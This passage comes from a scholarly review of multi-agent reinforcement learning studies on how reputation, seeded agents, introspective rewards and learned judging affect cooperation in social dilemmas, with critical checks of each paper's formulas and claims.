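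These are preliminary results from a doctoral project, and they do not show which difference from the 2021 study was decisive. But they make it likely that Q-learning can exploit reputations under some conditions. Anastassacos and colleagues found only that ten slow learners with no head start failed to do so. That failure is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on evolutionary predictions, since those predictions do not depend on learning rates or on what an agent can observe about itself.

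### Seeding the population with reciprocators

The first remedy was to place seeded agents among the learners. These agents always follow action rule 5 instead of learning, so under stern judging they keep a good reputation except when the observer makes a mistake. Anastassacos and colleagues varied the number of seeded agents in populations of ten, with *b* = 5, and trained the learners for 50,000 episodes.

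Cooperation rose abruptly when 20 per cent of the agents were seeds. A short calculation explains this threshold. Suppose all other agents defect. With one seed among ten agents, a learner meets the seed in one encounter out of nine, so a good reputation is worth 5 × 1/9, or about 0.56 points, in its next encounter. That is less than the 1 point the learner gives up by helping. With two seeds, a good reputation is worth about 1.11 points, and helping becomes slightly better than refusing.

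In larger populations, seeds must therefore make up a share of about *c*/*b*, and Anastassacos and colleagues found that the required proportion stayed the same whatever the number of agents. The calculation also suggests that 10 per cent would be enough at a *b*/*c* ratio of 10, but they tested seeding only at a ratio of 5.

Most learners adopted the seeds' rule. They did not help everyone, which stern judging discourages, or settle on the mirror image, action rule 10. The seeds always had the label 1 and helped only agents who also had it, so they established what the label meant before the learners could agree on the opposite meaning.

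Anastassacos and colleagues repeated the experiment under rule 0, and seeding did not produce cooperation. They take this as evidence that seeds need an effective assessment rule. But under rule 0 everybody has a bad reputation, so seeds that follow action rule 5 almost never help anyone. The experiment therefore compared seeds that help with seeds that rarely do. It would have been more informative to test seeds that help everyone under stern judging, because that would have shown whether the learners needed examples of helping based on reputation or only more cooperative partners.

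Fixed agents can also influence populations that adapt by selection. Pires and Santos (2025) put an artificial agent with a fixed strategy into an evolving population in which everyone judges privately. A limited number of interactions with it changed how reputations were distributed, so that the others widely accepted justified refusals and cooperated more. In the 2021 study, where reputations were already public and the judgements already correct, the seeds instead gave the learners a reason to care about their reputation from the start.

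### Rewards for introspection

The second remedy changed the rewards themselves. After each encounter, an agent also calculates what it would have earned by playing against a copy of itself. Anastassacos and colleagues call this introspection. It is an intrinsic reward, meaning one that designers build into the agent and that the game does not pay. The total reward is

$$R_i = \alpha U_i + (1-\alpha) S_i$$

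where $U_i$ is the agent's payoff in the actual encounter and $S_i$ its payoff against the copy. The imaginary encounter does not affect anyone's reputation.

In the paper's formula, a higher *α* means less introspection, and an agent with *α* = 1 is an ordinary Q-learner. But the text describes *α* as the level of introspection, and it attributes the cooperation rate of around 50 per cent at *α* = 1 to introspection completely drowning out the signal from the environment. The results fit the text better, since ordinary Q-learners did not reach 50 per cent even at a ratio of 10. The formula therefore probably has the two weights swapped. The paper also gives two values for the best *α*, 0.8 and 0.6.

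To see what introspection does, let *w* be the weight on the imaginary encounter, and compare an agent that helps both its partner and its copy with one that helps neither. Helping the partner lowers the total reward by (1 − *w*)*c*, and cooperating with the copy raises it by *w*(*b* − *c*). Helping both is therefore better if

$$w > \frac{c}{b}$$

With *b* = 5, cooperation earns more than defection once the weight on introspection exceeds 0.2. At a weight of 0.6, an agent that cooperates loses 0.4 points and gains 2.4. At 0.4, the weight that the printed formula would imply for *α* = 0.6, it loses 0.6 and gains 1.6. At either weight, an agent that treats its partner as it would treat itself earns more by cooperating, even if nobody rewards its reputation. The same condition applies to a population in which agents meet others of their own type with an additional probability of *w*, and Anastassacos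 and colleagues cite such models of assortative matching to justify the method.

Cooperation reached only 75 per cent at best, even though almost 90 per cent of the learned strategies were conditional. Some agents had learned action rule 5 and others action rule 10. Under stern judging, agents that use rule 5 keep good reputations and agents that use rule 10 keep bad ones. Members of each group help one another and refuse to help the other group. With five agents in each group, a random partner comes from an agent's own group four times out of nine, so cooperation falls to about 44 per cent. With nine agents in one group and one in the other, it is 80 per cent.

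An ordinary self-interested agent in the minority would earn more by joining the majority. Introspection weakens this incentive because an agent and its copy have the same label and rule, and they cooperate whichever group the agent belongs to.

Both conventions also appear in the 2016 model by Santos and colleagues. In their calculations for 50 agents, the whole population uses rule 5 about half of the time and rule 10 the other half, with high cooperation in both cases. Copying spreads one complete rule through the population, so its members usually agree on what the labels mean, although it doesn't matter which meaning they choose. In the 2021 study, each learner had to choose a meaning separately.

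Seeds solve the problem that introspection leaves open. With an *α* of 0.6, only 5 per cent of the agents had to be seeds for cooperation to reach at least 90 per cent. This result must come from a population larger than ten, since 5 per cent of ten is half an agent, but Anastassacos and colleagues do not give the size. Cooperation of 90 per cent is close to the maximum, because even agents that have all learned action rule 5 cooperate in only about 90 per cent of encounters. They choose at random a tenth of the time, so they make the wrong choice in about one encounter out of 20. Stern judging then gives them a bad reputation, and their next partner refuses to help them as well.

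### When agents also assign the reputations

In the last experiments, Anastassacos and colleagues removed the central observer. For every encounter, the program chose a third agent at random to judge both players. This agent saw each player's action and the reputation of that player's opponent, then labeled each player 0 or 1. Agents received no reward for judging, so they had to learn how to judge from the rewards they earned as players, although most of the benefits of an accurate label go to other agents.

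Without any remedy, the learners soon defected unconditionally. Reputations then had no effect on anyone's payoff, so the learners could not discover how to assign them usefully. Seeding was much less effective than before. Even when half of the population were seeds, the learners cooperated with one another only 30 per cent of the time. Introspection worked better, but it did not lead agents to a common strategy. With both remedies (50 per cent seeds and an *α* of 0.6), cooperation reached 80 per cent.

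Part of the difficulty may come from additional errors. The central observer assigned the wrong label once in a thousand judgements. If learners also choose their judgements at random a tenth of the time, as the set-up suggests, they assign an unintended label about once in 20 judgements.

With both remedies in place, agents coordinated on image scoring (assessment rule 3) about 75 per cent of the time. By contrast, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) found in *Stern-Judging* that stern judging consistently won when selection acted on the assessment rules themselves. Image scoring may be easier to learn because a judge can ignore the partner's reputation, which is unreliable while agents are still learning how to assign it. Anastassacos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

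Anastassacos and colleagues describe the combination of image scoring and action rule 5 as a stable equilibrium, but this is doubtful, because image scoring gives agents a reason to help bad partners as well. Geng and colleagues found that discriminators can be stable under image scoring, but in their model agents always refused bad partners and learned only how to treat good ones. Chiva Gil's learners could help or refuse either kind, and under image scoring they ended up defecting.

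The seeded agents may explain why cooperation survived in the 2021 experiment. They made up half of the population and kept refusing to cooperate with partners who had bad reputations, whatever the learners did, so defection was always punished.

### Whether a norm emerged

Researchers have summarised the 2021 study very differently. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* that cooperation emerges when learning agents share a norm for assigning reputations. Musolesi co-wrote both that paper and the 2021 study. According to Lin and colleagues, the 2021 study found that cooperation does not arise without seeds or an introspective bonus. Their summary is more accurate, because the first ten learners shared a norm and still mostly defected.

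In the experiments with a central observer, the designers imposed the assessment rule on everyone, so it did not emerge from learning. They also chose the action rule and gave it to 20 per cent of the population. The remaining agents could have ignored it, but they learned to follow it because it brought higher rewards. This is a limited form of emergence, comparable to a custom that a few determined people introduce and others find worth following.

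The case for emergence is weaker when agents assign the reputations. Half of the agents were seeds with a fixed action rule, and the introspective reward made the other half favour cooperation before they had learned anything about reputations. It is also unclear whether the learners developed their assessment rule themselves. They settled on image scoring, although stern judging has better theoretical support, but the seeds presumably made about half of the judgements, and Anastassacos and colleagues do not state which rule the seeds used. If it was image scoring, the learners adopted a rule that already determined about half of all reputations.

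One could test how much depends on the seeds by letting them learn too once cooperation is established. Under stern judging, action rule 5 should survive, because an agent that departs from it loses more than it gains. Under image scoring, agents would have a reason to start helping everyone, which could let defectors return. Anastassacos and colleagues report no such test, so their experiments show that learners can adopt a norm while the seeds maintain it, but not that learners can maintain it alone.

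## Agents that value a good reputation or learn how to assign one

Learning agents often fail to discover that a good reputation benefits them, because the benefits arrive later and come from other agents. Designers can address this with an intrinsic reward that penalizes an agent as soon as its reputation falls behind. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compares agents given such a reward with groups of people playing the same video game. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiment and discusses the model in more detail.

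### Cleaning the river

In the game, Clean Up, five players move around a grid of 23 by 16 squares that contains an orchard and a river. Players earn one point for each apple they collect. Pollution keeps building up in the river, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow. Above a certain level, none grow. Players can remove pollution with a water beam, but they have to leave the orchard to do it. Everybody benefits from a clean river, including players who stay in the orchard. Players can also fine one another. A fine takes 4 points from the player who imposes it and 40 from the target.

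In Clean Up, an agent sees an image of its surroundings and chooses small movements. It cooperates by cleaning, which takes a long sequence of these movements. There are too many possible images to list in a Q-table, so the researchers used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network turns what the agent sees into a probability for each movement. Training adjusts the network so that movements that led to more reward become more likely. Each agent has its own network and learns only from its own experience.

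Agents also receive figures for how much each of the five players has recently cleaned. An agent's total reward is its points from the game plus an intrinsic reward:

$$r_i = -\alpha \max(\bar{c} - c, 0) - \beta \max(c - \bar{c}, 0)$$

Here *c* is the amount the agent has cleaned and $\bar{c}$ is the group's average. *α* varies between agents from 2.4 to 3.0, and *β* from 0.16 to 0.20. With values in the middle of these ranges, an agent 4 units below the average loses 10.8 points, and one 4 units above it loses 0.72. The agents therefore mainly avoid cleaning less than the others, and to a small extent avoid cleaning more.

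This reward is never positive, and it is zero when nobody cleans, so agents have no built-in preference for cleaning. By the end of training, it was also small compared with the reward from apples. Hughes and colleagues think it nudges the group towards behaviour that selfish learners would not have found.

### People and agents compared

In the experiment, 120 people and 120 agents for each condition played in groups of five. In the identifiable condition, every player had its own colour and everybody could see how much each player had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same, and people saw only their own contribution while agents received corrupted figures.

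Both people and agents cleaned more when they were identifiable, and their groups earned more. The table shows the percentage of variation explained by whether they were identifiable, excluding variation attributed to other causes in the statistical tests. These percentages are calculated from the test results that Hughes and colleagues report.

| Measure | Effect of being identifiable | Variation explained, agents | Variation explained, people |
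|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of cleaning | higher | 78% | 39% |
| Group's total reward | higher | 87% | 22% |
| Taking turns at the river | more | 71% | 9% |
| Dividing the river into territories | less | 58% | 31% |

All four effects go in the same direction for agents and people, but they are much larger for agents. The match in the amount of cleaning is weak evidence for the model, because the agents' intrinsic reward depends on the figures that the anonymous condition corrupts. Turn taking is a better test, since the reward does not favour taking turns over dividing up the river. Groups of both agents and people tended to earn more when they took turns more. But the condition explains only 9 per cent of the variation in how much people took turns.

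Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn taking is easier to learn. When a player leaves the river, apples soon become scarcer unless another player takes its place, so the others get a clear signal. Five players moving more or less at random would discover territories only if each happened to stay in a separate part of the river.

Anonymity also helps distinguish this model from others. For example, agents that dislike earning much more than the rest of the group cooperate in Clean Up, but this motive depends on how rewards are distributed, not on who cleaned. Hughes and colleagues therefore expect anonymity to make no difference to such agents. They do not claim that concern for reputation necessarily explains what people did. People might also have cleaned because they feared fines, since players can more easily fine someone who never cleans if they can identify that person.

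The agents learned how and when to clean, but the designers decided that cleaning was good and built this standard into the reward. Hughes and colleagues list this as a limitation. The standard resembles image scoring, since an agent gets the same credit whether or not the others deserve its help. A poor reputation lowers an agent's reward even if nobody treats it worse, so the agents can cooperate without indirect reciprocity.

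### Neighbours who learn to judge

In the 2021 study by Anastassacos and colleagues, learners that had to assign reputations themselves received no reward for judging well, and they soon defected unless they had help. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) train judging separately in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, Learning with Reputation Reward, gives each agent one neural network for acting and another for judging. In the main experiments, each of 400 agents on a square grid plays with its four neighbours.

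1. The first network observes the agent's own reputation and those of its neighbours. It then chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and the agent makes the same move against all four.
2. The agent collects its payoffs.
3. The second network observes what the neighbours did and how others have judged them, and gives each neighbour a score between 0 and 1.
4. The agent's own reputation moves towards the average of the scores it has received from its neighbours.

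An agent's reputation then changes how much its payoff counts as a reward:

$$\text{reward} = [\,w + (1 - w)P\,] \times \text{payoff}$$

*P* is the agent's reputation and *w* is a weight that the designers choose. With *w* = 0.5, a payoff counts in full if the agent's reputation is 1 and counts half if it is 0. With *w* = 1, reputation makes no difference.

Agents learn to judge by comparing what they earn from each neighbour with what they earn from their neighbours on average. If lowering a defector's score leads it to cooperate later, the judge benefits. The printed formula adds these differences over all neighbours, which always gives zero, so the program presumably treats each neighbour separately. Agents also lose reward if the scores they give differ from those that others give the same agent. A small penalty worked best. In the hardest game tested, cooperation was lowest when agreement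 counted as much as payoff.

Ren and colleagues compared their method with two others. In the first, agents saw only their neighbours' past actions. In the second, agents assigned and saw reputations, but these did not affect their rewards. When two agents play, each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the cooperator gets *S*.

| Game | *T*, *S* | Past actions only | Reputation seen but not rewarded | Reputation rewarded |
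|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.1, −0.1 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.3, −0.3 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Snow Drift | 1.1, 0.1 | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Snow Drift | 1.3, 0.3 | 49% | 98% | 99% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.9, −0.1 | 10% | 98% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.7, −0.3 | 28% | 99% | 100% |

Seeing reputations was almost enough in five of the six games. Only in the harder Prisoner's Dilemma did cooperation depend on the reputation reward.

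Cooperation developed much as moralists spread on Helbing and colleagues' grid. Defectors became more common at first, while agents were still learning to judge them. The surviving cooperators formed clusters, which grew once defectors consistently received low scores.

### What the learned judgements are worth

After training, cooperators had an average reputation of about 0.75 and defectors had an average below 0.1, even when temptation was high. The agents had therefore learned something close to image scoring. Ren and colleagues report that their method consistently outperforms fixed assessment rules, but this advantage depends on the weight *w*. The table shows cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with *S* = −0.33.

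| How agents judge | *T* = 1.30 | *T* = 1.33 | *T* = 1.35 | *T* = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, *w* = 0.5 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Learned, *w* = 0.6 | 82% | 55% | 33% | 15% |
| Learned, *w* = 0.7 | 15% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Image scoring | 80% | 53% | 28% | 11% |
| Simple standing | 52% | 47% | 42% | 37% |
| Stern judging | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a weight of 0.6, which the paper's other robustness tests appear to use, learned judgements did only slightly better than image scoring, and worse than simple standing at the two highest temptations. Learned judgements were clearly best at a weight of 0.5, but the fixed rules might also have done better at that weight.

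Stern judging probably failed because agents make the same move against all their neighbours. If two neighbours are good and two are bad, half of the agent's interactions count as bad under stern judging, whichever move it makes.

The weight can determine whether cooperating or defecting is more rewarding. For example, when an agent's four neighbours all cooperate and *T* = 1.37, cooperating gives it a payoff of 4 and a reputation of about 0.75, while defecting gives it a payoff of 5.48 and a reputation close to 0. At a weight of 0.5, the rewards are 3.50 for cooperating and 2.74 for defecting. At 0.6 they are 3.60 and 3.29. At 0.7 they are 3.70 and 3.84, so defecting is more rewarding even for an agent surrounded by cooperators.

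The method is fragile in other ways. At *T* = 1.30, cooperation fell from 82 to 35 per cent when a tenth of the agents cared only about their payoffs, and to zero when 30 per cent did. It fell to 1 per cent when each agent had eight neighbours instead of four, but rose to 97 per cent with three.

Agents in this study learned both how to act and how to judge. The designers made a higher reputation always bring a higher reward to an agent with a positive payoff, so the agents did not have to agree on which label was the good one, unlike the learners in the 2021 study.

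### Judgements learned from payoffs alone

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods like this are sensitive to how designers balance reputation against payoff. The results for different weights support this objection. They also point out that multiplying a payoff by reputation increases losses as well as gains, so an agent that helps a defector loses more if it has a good reputation.

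This second problem is less serious on Ren and colleagues' grid than in games with one partner at a time. On the grid, a cooperator gains 1 point from each neighbour that cooperates and loses 0.33 points to each that defects (*S* = −0.33), so its total payoff is negative only if all four neighbours defect. In a game with a single partner, a cooperator loses points whenever the partner does not return its help.

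Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, does not reward agents for their reputation. Ten agents belong to a social network, and each has a private opinion of every agent, scored from −1 to 1. An agent uses three neural networks at each step.

1. The first combines the agent's opinions with those of its neighbours in the network, which represents gossip.
2. The program pairs the agents at random. The second network chooses an action from the agent's opinion of its partner and its estimate of its own reputation.
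3. The third revises the opinion of the partner, using the last two encounters between them.

The agent trains all three networks to increase its payoffs. If an action turns out badly, training changes the network that chose it and the networks that formed the opinion behind it. Agents can therefore learn to form opinions that help them choose well, although nobody tells them what a good opinion is.

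Song and colleagues first placed one such agent among nine agents with fixed rules. In one test, the others defected on anyone whose reputation was not above 0.5. The learner cooperated until its reputation passed 0.5, and the others then cooperated with it. When the learner was central in the network, its good opinion of the others also spread, and they began to cooperate with one another. In a mixed population, the learner cooperated slightly less with two agents that always cooperated, so it had also learned some selective exploitation.

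In the harder test, all ten agents learned from scratch. They played a donation game in which helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.3 and raised the recipient's by 0.5. Cooperation reached 72.6 per cent on a network where a few agents had many links and most had few. Agents with the same basic learning algorithm but no reputation networks ended up defecting. The improvement was only moderate in the more complex Coin Game, where agents on a small grid should leave coins of the other agent's colour alone.

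Song and colleagues also report more cooperation with their method than with Ren and colleagues' method. They lowered the cost of helping to 0.1 for this comparison because the older method did poorly in harder games. If both agents act as donors, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma with *T* = 1.25 and *S* = −0.25 on Ren and colleagues' scale, which is milder than the game in which Ren and colleagues report 98 per cent cooperation. The older method therefore probably did worse largely because agents played in random pairs instead of playing four games at a time on a grid.

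### Whether the new method is less sensitive

COOPER removes the weight on reputation, but its results depend heavily on other choices. The figures below are for the game with a cost of 0.3 on the same type of network.

| Change from the standard set-up | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| None (10 agents, all opinions start at 0, honest gossip) | 72.6% |
| 30 agents | 39.8% |
| 60 agents | 33.6% |
| All opinions start at −1 | 56% |
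| Opinions start at random values | 48% |
| All opinions start at 1 | 38% |
| Agents can misreport their opinions | 47% |

The larger populations had the same amount of training as the smaller ones, so they might have cooperated more with longer training. The effect of the starting opinions is harder to dismiss, because a designer has to choose a starting value without knowing which will work.

The method also has its own weight for how strongly training pulls an agent's opinions towards those of its neighbours. Song and colleagues set it to 0 when all agents learned and to 0.5 when a learner joined agents with fixed rules. They recommend searching for the best value in each environment. Their claim that agents learn from payoffs alone is therefore accurate when all agents learn together, apart from a standard bonus for exploration, but the method still needs tuning.

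### The rule the agents invented

When all the agents were linked to each other, they converged on a surprising rule. An agent's opinion of its partner fell by about 1 after the agent cooperated with that partner and rose by about 1 after the agent defected. The agent cooperated if its opinion was above −0.3 and defected if that opinion was below −0.6.

Two agents cooperate when both opinions are at 0. Their opinions then fall to −1, so they defect in the next round, which brings the opinions back to 0. The pair keeps alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so each agent earns 0.2 in one round and nothing in the next. This is half of what it would earn if both always cooperated.

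Song and colleagues describe this as an equilibrium. They check an agent that defects once when it should have cooperated and then returns to the rule. It earns 0.5 and then loses 0.3, which leaves it with the same 0.2 over two rounds as if it had followed the rule. But an agent that always defects averages 0.25 a round instead of 0.1, because a partner who follows the rule still cooperates every second round. The simplified rule is therefore not an equilibrium, though gossip might deter constant defection in the full system.

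Unlike the 2021 learners, the agents learned a shared pattern of judging and acting without seeds or an imposed assessment rule. It is doubtful that this pattern is a moral norm, because defectors are not worse off and an opinion mainly records whether it is the agent's turn to help. Agents at the edge of a less connected network learned a more generous pattern. They cooperated except after a round of mutual cooperation, when they sometimes defected.

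### Fairness between groups and uncertain games

Some agents can receive much less help than others even when the rate of cooperation is high. Smit and Santos studied this in 2024 with assessment rules that they imposed. They divided the population into a majority of 90 per cent and a minority of 10 per cent. They applied one of 16 second-order rules to encounters within a group and one of the same 16 to encounters between groups, which gives 256 combinations. Agents could also consider group membership when deciding whom to help. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's.

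They first calculated which strategies are stable under each combination when helping gives the recipient 5 points and takes 1 point from the helper. If the majority always defects, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members. A minority agent meets another one in only about a tenth of its encounters, so a good reputation within the group is worth about 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points, less than the 1 point an agent loses by helping. The majority can still cooperate if the minority defects.

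Not all fair rules led to much cooperation, and some biased rules led to fair outcomes. For example, combining stern judging within groups with simple standing between them holds agents to a stricter standard with their own group, but agents can still reach a stable state in which they ignore group membership and cooperate at a high rate. All the combinations with the best results used either stern judging or simple standing for each kind of encounter. Under some other biased combinations, the majority helped only its own members and the minority always defected.

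Cooperation broke down completely when agents used image scoring within groups. But image scoring between groups did little harm as long as agents used stern judging or simple standing within them. Using image scoring between groups could be useful where observers know little about outsiders' reputations.

When Smit and Santos replaced the calculation with their Q-learners, some combinations that were fair and cooperative in theory produced less cooperation, less fairness or both, even with a benefit ten times the cost. Stern judging and its close variants again performed well. The contrast with Ren and colleagues' grid suggests that stern judging can work for learners if reputations are public and agents decide separately how to treat each partner. Smit and Santos's agents learned whom to help, including whether to discriminate, but not how to judge.

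Learners may also be unsure whether a situation calls for cooperation at all. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained agents on two-player public goods games in which contributions were multiplied by different factors. Agents saw only a noisy estimate of the factor. If the factor is below 1, contributing lowers the players' combined payoff. Between 1 and 2 the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above 2 each player does better by contributing, whatever the other does.

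This uncertainty reduced cooperation even in games where contributing was in an agent's own interest. Imposing stern judging raised cooperation again, and so did the 2021 study's reward for doing well against a copy of oneself. Orzan and colleagues adapted the assessment rule so that reputations stayed the same when the factor was below 1. But the rule used the true factor, which the agents did not know, so an agent that mistook a dilemma for a game in which contributing was wasteful could lose its good reputation.

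### Reputation and how agents explore

Reputation can also influence how an agent learns, even if it has no effect on how others treat that agent. In Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, Q-learners on a grid of 200 by 200 play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. They explore more when their reputation is lower than their neighbours'. Agent *i* acts at random with probability

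$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon_0^{\,1 + \tanh[\eta (R_i - \bar{R})/100]}$$

where $R_i$ is the agent's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100, $\bar{R}$ is its neighbours' average, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the normal exploration rate, usually 2 per cent. The function tanh keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1. With *η* = 1, an agent 50 points below its neighbours explores about 12 per cent of the time, and one 50 points above them only about 0.3 per cent.

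Having agents with low reputations explore more favours cooperation because most of them are defectors, who sometimes cooperate when they act at random. Agents with high reputations are mostly cooperators, and random actions would make some of them defect. When Li and colleagues made agents with high reputations explore more instead, cooperation declined.

A second mechanism changed how much behaviour affected reputation. Normally, cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Li and colleagues increased the gain for cooperators with low reputations and the loss for defectors with high ones, for example to 3. This also raised cooperation, and the two mechanisms together worked better than either alone.

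In the main experiments, however, reputation was also part of the reward, with a weight of 60 per cent. When the payoff for defecting on a cooperator was *b* = 1.6, reputation could add up to 3.84 points and the game at most 2.56. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments without the reputation reward. Adjusted exploration still increased cooperation, so its effect does not depend on agents valuing reputation.

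When reputation had an intermediate weight, cooperation often settled at about 60 per cent, with cooperators and defectors in a rough chessboard pattern. The agents could not reward cooperators or avoid defectors, because they saw only their own previous action. They learned whether to keep cooperating, but the designers supplied the assessment rule and its effect on exploration.

### Reputation and what agents learn from others

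Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, let reputation determine how much an agent learns from its neighbours' success. Each agent sees how many cooperators there are among itself and its four neighbours. Its reputation rises by a fixed amount when it cooperates and falls by the same amount when it defects, within a range from 0 to 1. The reward it learns from is

$$F = (1 - \bar{R}) \times \text{own payoff} + \bar{R} \times \text{neighbours' average payoff}$$

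where $\bar{R}$ is the average reputation of the neighbours. Among agents with poor reputations, an agent therefore learns from its own payoff. Among agents with excellent reputations, it learns only from what its neighbours earn.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent receives 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1 + *b* for defecting on a cooperator and −*b* for cooperating with a defector. The population could reach full cooperation for *b* up to 0.42. At higher values it changed abruptly to full defection, with a range in between where either outcome was possible. At *b* = 0.47, some runs ended with no cooperation and others with about 80 per cent. Cooperation also required agents to learn slowly and weight future rewards heavily.

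Zhao and colleagues argue that reputation promotes cooperation here by changing how agents use social information, and not by rewarding cooperative acts directly. But their formula does change the immediate reward for cooperating. An agent that cooperates instead of defecting lowers its own average payoff by *b* and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + *b*)/4. Cooperating therefore brings the higher reward as soon as

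$$\bar{R} > \frac{4b}{1 + 5b}$$

At *b* = 0.42, this requires an average reputation above 0.54 among the neighbours. Reputations start at an average of 0.5, so clusters of cooperators can soon pass the threshold, and each new cooperator then makes cooperation more rewarding for its neighbours. Where reputations fall first, each new defector makes cooperation less rewarding. The agents learn when to cooperate, but the designers built in the standard for a good reputation and a concern for others that grows with reputation.

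## What the earlier studies left untested

In several of these studies, designers gave learning agents a standard of good behaviour before training began. This casts doubt on a claim by Tennant and colleagues (2023), who describe research on static policies and on reputation, then write that "no studies investigated the impact of pre-defined moral norms in social dilemmas". They don't add "to our knowledge", so a single counterexample would refute the claim.

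Whether an earlier study is a counterexample depends on four questions.

- Do the agents learn, or do they keep one policy for life?
- Is the game a social dilemma?
- Did the designer fix the norm before learning started?
- Does the norm sit in the agents' reward, in their strategy, or in the assessment rule that observers use?

Where a norm is placed determines why an agent would follow it. An agent with a norm in its fixed strategy follows it whatever happens. A norm in the assessment rule influences a self-interested agent only if others treat that agent differently because of its reputation. A norm in the reward gives the agent a motive of its own, but the agent still has to learn which actions satisfy the norm. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues, 2022) proposes another option, which is to change the objective that training optimises and leave the reward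 as it is.

The table applies the four questions to studies described earlier.

| Study | Do the agents learn? | Is it a dilemma? | Is the norm fixed beforehand? | Where is the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's norms game (1986) | no | yes | its content, but not its strength | strategy |
| Salahshour's two games (2022) | no | the first game | no | strategy |
| Q-learners under stern judging (2021) | yes | yes | yes | assessment rule |
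| Reputation-conscious agents in Clean Up (2021) | yes | yes | yes | reward |

The last two rows are already a problem for the literal claim. McKee, Hughes and colleagues trained agents in Clean Up whose own reward penalised them for cleaning less than the group's average. That standard differs from an ordinary moral norm mainly in having no fixed level, because it depends on how much the others clean. Tennant and colleagues could reply that stern judging determined how observers labelled the Q-learners, while the learners learned only from their payoffs. This reply does not work for the Clean Up agents, because the standard was part of their reward.

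### Learning which side to drive on

Researchers had combined norms with learning agents long before 2023. In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau (2007) proposed a model in which each agent learns a policy by playing the same game with many different partners. They focused on games where several combinations of actions bring the same best payoff, and asked whether the whole population would settle on one.

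Suppose that two drivers who meet each earn 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 if they don't, and that 60 per cent of the population happens to keep right. A learner then earns an average of 0.6 by keeping right and 0.4 by keeping left, so it keeps right more often, which makes keeping right more rewarding for everyone else. Learning can therefore turn a small accidental majority into a convention.

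These agents learn, but they play a coordination game rather than a social dilemma, and the designer doesn't choose a side for them. The study therefore doesn't test the claim of Tennant and colleagues.

*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) is an intermediate case, in which the designers supply a moral motive in advance and the agents work out the norms. The motive is prosociality, a concern for others, added so that the resulting norms produce fairer outcomes.

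### Rewards for outcomes and rewards for obeying a rule

Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that others had already changed learners' rewards to make the learners less selfish. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues gave agents inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards. In 2020, McKee and colleagues used social value orientation, psychology's term for how a person weighs their own rewards against those of others. According to Tennant and colleagues, both kinds of reward can promote cooperation in social dilemmas. However, inequity-averse agents were exploited when they met other types of agent, and agents trained in populations with diverse preferences learned more robust strategies.

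In both cases the agents learn, the game is a dilemma, and the designer sets the reward beforehand. But the reward depends on how much each agent ends up with, whereas a norm such as "do not defect on someone who cooperated" concerns the action.

An aversion to inequality can conflict with a norm against defecting on someone who has just cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the 2023 study, suppose the other player cooperated in the last round but defects in this one. If the agent also defects, each earns 2, so the outcome is equal but the agent has broken the norm. If the agent cooperates, it keeps the norm but earns 1 while the other player earns 4, the most unequal outcome in the game.

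With this distinction, the claim still holds despite the two studies, but less of the 2023 work was new. Two of the five moral rewards that Tennant and colleagues tested depend only on the players' payoffs, so they belong with inequity aversion rather than with norms. Inequity aversion is itself close to a moral norm, but like any social preference, it need not be shared.

### Stenseke's virtuous agents

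*Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) came much closer to the missing experiment. It appeared in October 2022, about three months before Tennant and colleagues first released their paper. In a tragedy of the commons, individuals who each act in their own interest leave everyone worse off.

In Stenseke's simulation, 100 agents live on an island without food. Every day, each agent crosses one of four bridges to look for food and has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the water. A fallen agent survives only if another agent that crossed the same bridge rescues it, and a failed rescue kills both. Agents can also ask one another where the food is, and hungry agents can beg. Agents that attempt a rescue or share food get nothing directly in return, though they may need help themselves another day.

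An agent's courage, generosity and honesty, each a number between −1 and 1, determine how it responds to such requests. For example, an agent with positive generosity shares its food, and one with negative honesty lies about where food is. After each response, the agent adjusts the trait that produced it, according to whether the response raised or lowered its reward. Stenseke tested three kinds of reward.

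- Selfish agents gain reward by refusing to share food or attempt rescues.
- Agents under praise and blame gain reward when others praise them for helping or telling the truth, and lose it when others blame them for refusing or lying.
- A third kind of agent has a mixture of selfish and selfless aims.

In some runs, agents could also copy the traits of a "moral exemplar", a randomly chosen agent that had the same kind of reward and had accumulated more of it. The table shows average death rates over ten runs of 1,000 days.

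| Reward | Death rate | Death rate with exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (agents do not learn) | 2.45 | |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Mixture of selfish and selfless | 1.84 | 1.80 |

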